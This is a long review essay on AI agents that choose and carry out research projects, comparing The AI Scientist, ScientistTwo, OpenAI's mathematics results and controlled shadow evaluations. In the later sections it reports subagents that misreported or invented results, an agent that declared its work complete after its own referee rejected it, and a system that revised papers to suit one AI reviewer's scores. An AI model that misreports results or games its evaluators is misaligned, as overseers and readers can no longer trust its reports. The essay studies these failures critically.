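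In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call problem selection "categorically different" from problem solving. They say it combines theoretical significance, tractability, the needs of a community, limited resources and a human wish to understand, in ways that are hard to specify formally. Their main example is the search for solid electrolytes for batteries. The program MatterGen can generate materials with almost any specified property. But someone has to decide whether to ask for high conductivity, stability where the electrolyte meets the electrode, or ease of manufacture, and that requires judging which of these is holding the field back.

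They add that the right objective changes during an investigation. If a material performs much worse in the laboratory than in simulation, a system with a fixed score might discard it. A scientist might keep it, because the discrepancy could expose a fault in the simulation.

Simon held the opposite view, arguing that a scientist is a problem solver throughout and that formulating a problem is another search, this time through a "space of problems". In Milwaukee he had expected one kind of reasoning and observed another. The surprise led him to a new problem, how people decide when they cannot calculate the best option, and he was still working on it 52 years later. The subject also came partly from his professor, Jerry Kerwin, whose project on school boards and city governments had brought him to Milwaukee.

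Human scientists also inherit goals from teachers and funders. On the degree view, "advance this field" is a goal like any other, and an agent could derive questions from it much as the architect derives a heating system from "house". The later projects that raise a value from 10 to 30 are further steps in a longer plan. But Simon admitted to "waving my hands" at one point. He and his colleague Deepak Kulkarni had a program, KEKADA, that responded to surprising results by looking for explanations, but they had not worked out what it would need to make his own discovery.

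His practical advice also suggests that choosing a problem can be learned. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, a short 1995 paper, he calls a problem good if someone would care about the answer and the researcher has some idea of the first steps. He tells researchers to avoid "hot" topics unless they have an advantage over everyone else, such as a new instrument.

A machine might learn to predict what scientists will care about. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained one model on citation data to judge the likely impact of research ideas, then used that model to train a second one to propose ideas. The first model also worked on later papers and in fields outside its training data. This supports the view that choosing a question differs from answering one only in degree, but the standard for impact came from scientists' citations.

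*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the work of human research communities. Groups of agents took up the same tasks and methods as the communities but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, reaching only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. This suggests that choosing a direction is not uniquely hard for machines, since they did worse at finding a specific approach. The comparison measures agreement with people, so it could miss a good direction that people had overlooked. But in a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, so probably few of these were overlooked opportunities.

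The view that choosing a research question differs from answering one only in degree is right about most of the choices scientists make. It is possible to search among subgoals, questions and even fields, provided that some standard stays fixed. Bisht and colleagues concede part of this when they recommend training models on public peer reviews to teach them scientific judgement. But they accept claims of autonomy in mathematics too readily, on the grounds that a proof assistant can check results in seconds, because checking a proof does not show whether the theorem was worth proving.

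Choosing a research question differs in kind from answering one in that it requires a standard of worth. The goal "advance this field" leaves open what counts as an advance, and two agents could agree on every fact and still disagree about that. Planning further ahead wouldn't settle the disagreement. A chess program can plan many moves ahead because the rules define checkmate, and research has no equivalent. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called social policy problems "wicked", partly because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to aim at. They contrasted these with the "tame" problems of science, but dividing a research budget is a policy problem too.

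### Whether machines can compute curiosity and interest

Mario Krenn, a physicist who uses AI to design experiments, and the philosopher Heather Champion want to turn scientists' motives and aims into objectives that a computer could pursue. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), they ask for definitions that would apply equally to people and machines, but admit that they don't yet have adequate ones.

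For *understanding*, Krenn and Champion start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. This condition is hard to apply to a computer, which calculates everything. Krenn and Champion therefore propose a test in which a system shows its understanding by teaching an idea to someone else. The test needs people, so nobody can run it on a large scale. *Curiosity* already has a computable version, which rewards an agent for taking actions whose results it cannot predict. Agents with this reward have learned to play many video games without using the score.

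*Surprise* has two common measures. Shannon's surprisal, −log₂ p(x), measures how improbable an observation x was. Bayesian surprise measures how far x changes the agent's beliefs about a set of hypotheses h:

Σₕ p(h | x) · log₂ [ p(h | x) / p(h) ]

Any sequence of twenty tosses of a coin that the agent knows to be fair has a surprisal of 20 bits and a Bayesian surprise of zero. The agent might also give equal odds to two explanations of the lost arithmetic, that training erased the skill or that training only hid it. If a test then makes the agent 90% confident that the skill was hidden, the Bayesian surprise is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. The measure is useful for choosing experiments once someone has picked the hypotheses. But like the information term in Wei and colleagues' Level 3 formula, it does not account for importance. Evidence that moved the agent equally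 far on whether the engineer is left-handed would also score 0.53 bits.

*Interest* comes closest to what an agenda needs. Psychologists describe an interesting thing as new and complex, yet still something the person can understand. Krenn's SciMuse project asked more than 100 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society to rate AI-generated ideas. It now has over 4,000 ratings, but Krenn and Champion still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

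Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes by combining Bayesian surprise with predicted pleasantness, has been cited as an encouraging example for programs that would choose research questions. Human chefs confirmed that many of its recipes were new and good. IBM could predict pleasantness because it had data on how people rated flavours. A comparable program for science would need data on the worth of research questions, and citations are only a rough substitute.

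Krenn and Champion expect people to set the grand directions and allocate resources even in a world of successful artificial scientists, because those decisions also depend on ethics and the goals of society. This is more a claim about who should decide than an argument that machines couldn't.

### What an agent needs to set an agenda

The laboratory's table of three directions shows what an agent would need to draw up and act on such a table itself.

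An agent would need *self-directed exploration* to come up with candidate research questions. If it cannot look beyond its current target, it can only choose from a list that other people wrote. For example, somebody had to think of reading a model's knowledge from its weights before anyone could give that idea a 0.05 chance of success.

An agent would need *persistent knowledge* to fill in the columns, because estimates of chance and value come from earlier projects, including unpublished failures. An agent that forgets those projects will also keep returning to the same ideas. Two of Fujimura's consecutive runs, with no access to each other, produced seven matching pairs of candidate questions. Surprise also depends on knowledge because, as Simon points out, nobody can be surprised without expectations. Bisht and colleagues want agents to keep an explicit record of their beliefs and their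 confidence in each. Agents would add new hypotheses as they arise, and when one belief changed, they would update those that depend on it. Bisht and colleagues propose this for a single investigation, whereas an agenda would require keeping the record from one project to the next.

Finally, the agent would need *self-evaluation* to judge its progress, because reviews and citations come only after the money is spent. Halfway through the year, it would have to decide whether its chance of success is still 0.05 or has fallen to zero, and no scoring program exists for a question it has just invented.

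These three conditions are for choosing well, since an agent could choose at random without them. An agent that met all three could still choose badly. If it slightly overrated questions it could answer quickly, for example, it would remember its quick successes, explore near them and rate the results highly. Its agenda would narrow, though no single step would look like a mistake. Human science may already be narrowing in this way. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists using AI publish about three times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. Bisht and colleagues attribute the narrowing to a preference for problems that are easy to measure, though the figures alone don't establish the cause.

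Human scientists have colleagues who replicate and criticise their work. Other AI models may be a poor substitute, because they tend to have similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked for ten new hypotheses extending a materials-science paper. The effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 2.9 to 3.6 when the hypotheses came from ten different models instead of one. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* recommends keeping some resources for work that could reveal a mistaken choice, but an agent would follow that advice only if it or someone else wanted its mistakes corrected.

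If an agent is good at remembering, exploring and evaluating, and the laboratory lets it spend the budget, these capabilities could be enough for it to choose subgoals, questions and perhaps fields under a standard that people have given it. They don't supply the standard. The agent could revise it, but these capabilities alone would not give anyone else a reason to accept the revised standard.

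## Reports of systems that carried out whole research projects

Several teams have reported AI systems that took a research project from idea to finished result. The teams divided the work between people and machines in different ways. We can compare the projects by asking who chose the question, who chose the test of success, who decided when to stop, and who selected the results that other people saw.

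The oldest case predates language models. Ross King's robot Adam studied baker's yeast, in which some chemical reactions depend on enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam's software used a model of yeast metabolism to propose genes that might encode those enzymes, then chose experiments to run. Its robotic equipment grew yeast strains that lacked a proposed gene and measured how their growth differed. In 2009 King's group reported that Adam had made new discoveries about yeast genes, and that the group had confirmed some of these discoveries by hand. But Adam could only propose hypotheses of the form "this gene encodes that enzyme", and people had chosen that form, the organism and the measure of growth.

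### How The AI Scientist works

Sakana AI's program The AI Scientist covers much more of a project, though only in machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two versions. In the *template-based* version, people supply working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The program then goes through four steps:

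1. *Ideas.* A language model, prompted to act as an ambitious PhD student, proposes variations on the experiment and on its own earlier ideas. It gives each idea a hypothesis, a plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. *Novelty check.* The program searches a database of scientific papers in up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
3. *Experiments.* It plans up to five experiments, edits the code and runs each one for at most two hours. If the code crashes, it gets up to four attempts at a repair. It records the results in a journal, which informs the next experiment.
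4. *Writing.* It fills in a blank conference template section by section, looks for papers to cite and fixes formatting errors.

A separate automated reviewer then scores the paper.

Many ideas these systems generate never become papers. The preprint of Yamada, Lange and colleagues' *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the system, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced 81 complete papers from 154 ideas across three templates, at roughly $10 to $15 per paper. Not all of the papers were sound. One described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower was better on that measure.

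The *template-free* version starts from a broad topic, writes its own code, and replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one attempt, consisting of a script, its results and its plots. The program expands several nodes at once by writing a modified copy of each. Sometimes it picks a broken node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising working node based on its scores, training curves and plots. A model that can read images also checks the plots and marks a node as faulty if, for example, a legend is missing.

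The search has four stages, and the best node of one stage becomes the root of the next. The first stage ends when a basic prototype runs. In the second, the program adjusts settings until training stabilises and the code works on at least two datasets. The third stage runs the main experiments, and the fourth removes parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Both stages end when the computing budget runs out. No stopping rule ends a project because its question turned out to be uninteresting. Lu and colleagues call the third stage "research agenda execution", where "agenda" means the experiments for a single idea.

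### The workshop submission

In 2025, the team submitted three papers written by the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on the limitations of deep learning, including methods that had failed. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

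The team prompted the program with the workshop's theme and filtered its output at each stage. Yamada and colleagues report how much material each submission came from.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25, shared with the next paper | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

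People chose three papers from a total of 161 ideas, 30 experiment attempts and 37 write-ups, but did not edit the papers. They checked whether an idea suited the workshop and was realistic for the system, whether the code ran and tested the stated hypothesis, and whether the manuscript had broken citations or missing figures. For the pest paper, they also steered the ideas by changing the prompt to emphasise fields such as agriculture and public health, and by supplying suitable datasets.

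The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The paper on compositional regularization received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, but the team withdrew it, having planned to withdraw any accepted submission. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, so one acceptance was not an above-average result.

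The paper that passed review tested whether a neural network would get better at combining familiar parts into new expressions if training discouraged large changes in its internal representation from one input to the next, and found that it did not. The team later found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which makes the results less reliable. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the method acted on, and one reviewer's summary named the wrong part. Passing review showed that the manuscript met the workshop's standard, but the reviewers' comments give no sign that anyone examined the code closely enough to notice the overlap. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

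### Hypotheses from a system, experiments from people

In biology, systems have proposed hypotheses while people did the laboratory work. A scientist gives Google's AI co-scientist a research goal in plain language. Several agents then propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and develop the winners further. Google's researchers reported in 2025 that laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. People had chosen the disease, and experts helped decide which drugs to test.

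In another trial, researchers at Imperial College London asked the co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched an answer they had already found but not yet published. The unpublished answer was a good check on the hypothesis, but it also made the question easy to choose, because the researchers already knew it had an interesting answer.

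FutureHouse's Robin, also from 2025, carried out more of the research cycle. People asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested a laboratory test and a list of drugs. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to try next. The search led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The evidence came from cells in a dish, so it doesn't show that the drug would help patients.

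Robin chose which biological mechanism to target, which is a broader decision than choosing an experiment. But people had asked for a treatment for a disease, and that request already set the standard for what was worth pursuing.

### ScientistTwo and its review scores

ScientistTwo, a system from Google Cloud AI Research, starts from a problem that a human expert supplies. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports testing the system on 107 papers that leading machine-learning conferences had already accepted. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that people also supplied the datasets and measures from those papers. So human authors had already found each question and built a way to score the answers, and human reviewers had judged the work worth publishing.

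The system begins by listing the weaknesses of the published method. It generates ideas for fixing them, ranks the ideas by novelty and tries the best ones on a small part of the data. A critic agent rejects each idea, approves it for full testing or sends it back for adjustment. The system uses lessons from successes and failures to form new ideas until it has enough successes or reaches a preset number of rounds. It then tests which parts of the best method matter and writes a paper. ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer, criticises the draft, and the system runs further experiments in response until its score from ScholarPeer reaches 8 out of 10 or the allowed rounds run out. The process takes two to three days and costs about $3,800 per paper.

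ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so much of the average came from a minority of cases with large gains.

Nam and colleagues also say that ScientistTwo's papers earn higher average ratings from AI reviewers than human papers do. ScholarPeer gave them an average of 7.5, but this is weak evidence because the system revises its drafts to satisfy ScholarPeer. Two of ScientistTwo's developers also helped create ScholarPeer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a fairer test because it was not used in the revisions.

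| Source of the problems | Stanford score, human papers | Stanford score, ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlight papers | 6.1 | 5.7 |

Of the 107 human papers, 64 are spotlight papers, which ICML singled out for their quality. All 107 average about 5.8, slightly above ScientistTwo's 5.7. The comparison also favours the system, because its average leaves out the 21 problems on which it failed. The Stanford reviewer would accept 72% of the system's 86 papers, which amounts to an accepted paper for 58% of the 107 problems it attempted.

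The revisions seem to have partly suited one reviewer's preferences. On the ICML problems, a first round of review and new experiments raised the Stanford acceptance rate from 49% to 73.5%, so the extra work improved the papers by an outside measure. A second round raised the ScholarPeer score from 6.9 to 7.6, but the Stanford acceptance rate fell to 69.4%.

The Stanford reviewer may also be too generous. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, reports that the Stanford reviewer gave that system's papers an average of 5.00, while human experts gave them 3.23. Better evidence about ScientistTwo comes from nine experienced human reviewers, who compared 33 of its papers with accepted human papers. They rated the two groups equal overall, but preferred ScientistTwo's experiments and, very slightly, the humans' methods. This supports the claim that ScientistTwo is competent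 at improving published methods. Nam and colleagues concede that the system does not consistently reach spotlight quality, and they want future versions to go beyond local refinements.

ScientistTwo was also given its own result as the next problem. In three successive projects on the same question, how to break text into units for a language model, it improved on the previous best method by 10.9%, 9.6% and 8.2%.

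### OpenAI's mathematics releases

Mathematics has a stricter test of success than a reviewer's score. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. If the proof passes, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended theorem.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of ten results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of the model Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised them. OpenAI put the total cost of finding the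 solutions at roughly $2,000.

That figure covers only the problems the model solved. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many others it had tried without success. He also compared the release to what the mathematician Terence Tao calls "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. In August those roles were partly reversed, because the model found the arguments and people helped write them up, although mathematicians had posed the problems.

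Other critics questioned how new the results were. Scientific American reported that one result was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Much human mathematics also combines existing ideas, so this objection weakens claims of a great conceptual leap more than the claim that the model solved the problem.

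OpenAI published a much larger set in October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contains 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. According to The Next Web, the work on this manuscript did not follow the standard procedure.

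The Lean proofs are strong evidence that many of the theorems are correct, but they don't show how the problems were selected. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts, as well as the count of 722 manuscripts. A system that produced 722 manuscripts in a thousand attempts would be very different from one that needed a hundred thousand.

OpenAI had reported an earlier test more completely, including its failures. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented the company's attempts at all ten problems in a challenge set by outside mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were likely correct, but that experts had found an error in one that OpenAI had been confident about. The model worked under limited human supervision, and ten problems is a small sample.

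### Who made the four decisions

| Case | Question | Test of success | When to stop | Results shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | people set the type; Adam chose the genes | people | people, through the program's design | people |
| The AI Scientist, workshop papers | system, within a theme; people picked among its ideas | system chose measures; human reviewers judged the paper | designers' rules and budget | people |
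| AI co-scientist | people | people, in the laboratory | people | people |
| Robin | people chose the disease; Robin chose the mechanism | Robin proposed the test; people ran it | people | people |
| ScientistTwo | people, through a published paper | the paper's measures, then an AI reviewer | preset thresholds and limits | developers, who scored only successes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | people, from open problems | a correct proof | unclear | OpenAI |
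| OpenAI, October 2026 | unclear | a correct proof, formally checked for many | unclear | OpenAI |

The AI Scientist had the most freedom to choose its research question, because its workshop theme allowed many topics. Some other systems started with similar freedom. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a computational physics system that received a field, curated knowledge and human-designed review gates, and produced a manuscript in six days. Another system searched a corpus of mathematics papers for problems to solve. Kosmos, from FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific, had less freedom because it received a dataset and an objective.

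### What one success can show

A single well-documented success is enough to show that something is possible, regardless of how many other attempts failed. The workshop paper showed that an AI system could write a paper that passes peer review. To learn how often a system succeeds, we also need to know about the failures.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

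1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If only 2% of The AI Scientist's write-ups deserved acceptance, the chance of at least one good one among 37 would be 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53%. This calculation assumes the write-ups were independent, but the real ones shared ideas and experiments. Still, it shows how a weak system can produce a good paper if people can make many attempts and know which one to pick. Three workshop submissions, one of which was accepted, are too few to estimate the acceptance rate for papers selected in this way with much precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

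A system can need many attempts for each success. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), about a system that extends published papers, cites another system that needed about 5,000 ideas to produce 21 successes. Jr. AI Scientist itself tried about ten ideas for each paper it started from, and people filtered some of them. The paper concludes that review scores are not enough and that authors should inspect the work and report its errors honestly.

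A count of attempts during the final experiment still leaves out the work that came before it. Developers may spend months rewriting prompts, repairing the scaffold and dropping topics that the system handles badly. Yamada and colleagues are unusually open about their selection. ScientistTwo's 107 problems give a real success rate, but only for published problems with working code, so the rate is weak evidence of how the system would do on a problem nobody had yet formulated.

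### Claims of full autonomy

Sakana AI calls the workshop paper the first "fully AI-generated" paper to pass rigorous human peer review. Fujimura objects that people chose the research area and selected which outputs to show in such demonstrations. Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering, the program would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost.

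Their reply is right about who wrote the papers, since nobody edited the text, but it doesn't answer the objection about judgement. The program produced 37 write-ups, and people chose which ones to send to reviewers. Some of the checks they made, such as looking for missing figures, were clerical. But deciding whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is scientific work, and the system might have done worse if it had had to choose which papers to submit.

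Sakana AI can fairly say that two rival systems relied more on people. According to Yamada and colleagues, people wrote the related-work section of Carl's papers, and steered the experiments and made the figures for Zochi. Nam and colleagues also call ScientistTwo "fully autonomous", but they state that the human researcher defines the challenge, so the term covers only the work done after that.

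Fujimura addressed the selection problem by reporting every run. After he finished developing his system, he carried out a pilot run, froze the system and then completed four runs that he had registered in advance. He published the papers from all five, so readers can judge the typical output as well as the best. He amended the registration to include the pilot and disclosed the amendment. In each run, a model from a different family reran the study from its records before the agent revised the paper. Fujimura set the general area himself, as he had in the development runs.

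Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped lead the work on The AI Scientist, hopes for communities of AI agents that endlessly build on their own discoveries, though he says this would need more research (UBC, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). Yamada and colleagues admit that the present program often produces very similar ideas from one run to the next.

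## Controlled tests on fixed and open research tasks

When developers choose which projects to publish, outsiders cannot work out how often their systems fail. In a controlled test, the testers set the task, budget and scoring before an agent starts, and they report the result whatever it is. Some tests use fixed tasks, which are bounded problems with a given question and a checkable result. Others use open tasks, in which the agent has to decide what would make a good answer, and sometimes what to ask. Agents have improved very quickly on fixed tasks. On open tasks, they run experiments competently but still produce research that experts reject.

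### Tasks with a score

Anthropic gives its models code for training an AI model and asks them to make it run faster. The speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. An agent can measure whether each change helped by timing the program.

Faster training code doesn't speed up a whole research project by the same factor. Suppose one step takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of:

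1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If training takes up half of a project's time, making it 52 times faster makes the whole project 1.96 times faster, and no further work on the training code could make the project more than twice as fast. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) use this limit, known as Amdahl's law, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* to argue that if some parts of research stay slow, they will hold back AI progress as a whole.

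Anthropic's agents also did well on a problem from safety research. People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this by letting a weak model supervise the training of a strong one. The strong model often ends up better than its teacher but worse than it would have been with correct answers to learn from. The score is the share of that gap that a training method closes:

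share recovered = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

Each method is scored by how much of a gap it recovers between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Anthropic reports that two people recovered 23% of the gap in a week and its agents recovered 97%. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, those results would bring the strong model to 64.6% and 79.4%. Two people are a small sample, and the agents worked in parallel, which helps in any search where a program can score each attempt. Even so, the margin is very large for a problem that safety researchers take seriously.

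In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with a study of automated researchers working on ten alignment failures, cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Ten failures make a broader test than one training problem, but the agents were still assigned the problems they worked on.

Anthropic tested its own models, but other developers report similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among earlier tests an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. People had again chosen the measures, speed and model quality, before the agents began.

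### Unsolved problems with a checkable answer

Unsolved problems can still be bounded tasks. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain unsolved. In its FrontierMath Erdős run, Epoch AI tested AI on 68 of the unsolved ones within a fixed budget, and the AI solved two. MindStudio, a software company, identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra and says the solutions still have to hold up under expert review.

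These 68 Erdős problems were unsolved, but a correct proof or counterexample would settle each one, and the agent had no say in whether it had succeeded. Erdős had also recognized that the questions were interesting, so solving all 68 would not show that an agent could have thought of any of them.

The training code gives an agent more feedback along the way than the Erdős problems do. A program that runs 5% faster scores slightly better, and the agent can build on it. A partial proof earns no score, though, and may be hard to distinguish from a dead end. The Erdős problems are also far harder, since human mathematicians had failed to solve them, so we can't infer from the low success rate how much the lack of feedback matters.

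### The shadow evaluations

Tests on open research tasks require someone to judge the results, and conference reviewers are not very consistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

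Kirgis and colleagues devised the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The *Personas* paper, co-written by two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and others, was about the stable habits of behaviour that make up a language model's "persona". The question was whether people could break a persona down into separate traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights. The agent had to supply a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether they affected some behaviour that the training had not targeted.

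The *TabPFN* paper, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples it learned from. The agent had to design an alarm that went off when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The method also had to use a feature specific to this type of model, so that it would work less well, or not at all, on other types.

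The agents did not choose these questions, but they had to choose hypotheses, data and experiments, and judge when the evidence was good enough. The agent asked only to explain why a small model forgot arithmetic had to do the same.

Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, its own virtual machine and web access. It could delegate work to subagents and check its spending and remaining time at any point. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished PDF and the conference's review form. The agent was also instructed to use three outside AI reviewing tools.

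Both agents had a five-day deadline. They submitted drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time, so the researchers gave them another day. The researchers' only other interventions were to fix a software fault in OpenClaw and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors of the original papers rejected both results.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
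|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result in their papers. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Nearly all wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

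### How the agents spent six days

The human authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents began to have problems when they tested these hypotheses.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using mostly artificial changes to the data. With more than four days left, it changed its goal instead of looking for another approach, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could beat general-purpose methods. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. He added that, in his own experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work.

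The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. After seeing some encouraging results from the first, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after about five hours. Much later, a test against a rival technique overturned the main claim of its paper, and the agent responded by making smaller claims. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

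Each agent had started with its boldest idea. If an agent works from its boldest idea to its dullest and drops each after a small, inconclusive test, it will end up with the dullest one. Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too hastily in pilot runs and told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring, but the problem persisted.

The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own referee rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work much more slowly.

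The referee never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. It complained, for example, that the Personas agent had hand-picked its traits, as Africa did. But it mixed serious objections with trivial ones in long lists, and the agents gave them similar weight. They usually responded by adding a caveat or narrowing a claim. They also relied too heavily on the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

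Both agents made small corrections throughout, rerunning experiments and adding checks, but neither started over. They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did, although they used subagents for other jobs. They also lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given credit for.

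Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to please a reviewer. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The agents usually gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted those claims. Some of their experiments were weak, and the agents reported this honestly.

### How much two papers can show

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample. They ran five trials, counting two pilots and a later check with another model. The questions also came from ambitious conference papers, and agents might do better on more routine research. The tests can show that a particular kind of failure happens, but they can't give a success rate for open research.

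The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This could have affected their reviews. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side remark that he said he would leave out of a real review. A paper can do that and still be good. The agent had the question and some background, but it hadn't taken part in the conversations that made Africa and his coauthors care about the question.

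Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, though. The main objections were to hand-picked traits, a possibly circular measure, and a conclusion that didn't follow from the evidence. None of these depends on preferring the authors' own method, and the agents' AI referee raised similar objections without having written a rival paper.

The test's design may have encouraged the negative paper on TabPFN, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed to find an answer. A human researcher who had found nothing after six days would normally keep working or drop the project.

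There is also no comparison with people working under the same conditions. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. Nobody gave the same questions to capable researchers who were new to the topic and asked for a conference paper within a week. Many of them would surely fail. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have made the agents succeed, because the agents left most of their budgets unspent and the objections to their work concerned judgement. That is a good reply about these agents, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is between them and people working to the same deadline.

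Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and the other members of the core team also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and survey responses, and recruited co-authors with other views. Those co-authors disagree about the diagnosis, with some saying the agents lacked creativity and others saying the agents settled on a belief and could not abandon it.

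### Papers on questions the agents chose

In ResearchArena, agents choose the question as well as the method. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three coding agents a field of computer science, such as computer vision or operating-system design, and asked for a paper. Each agent found an idea, planned and ran experiments, and wrote up the results, with short guidelines for each stage. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 per paper.

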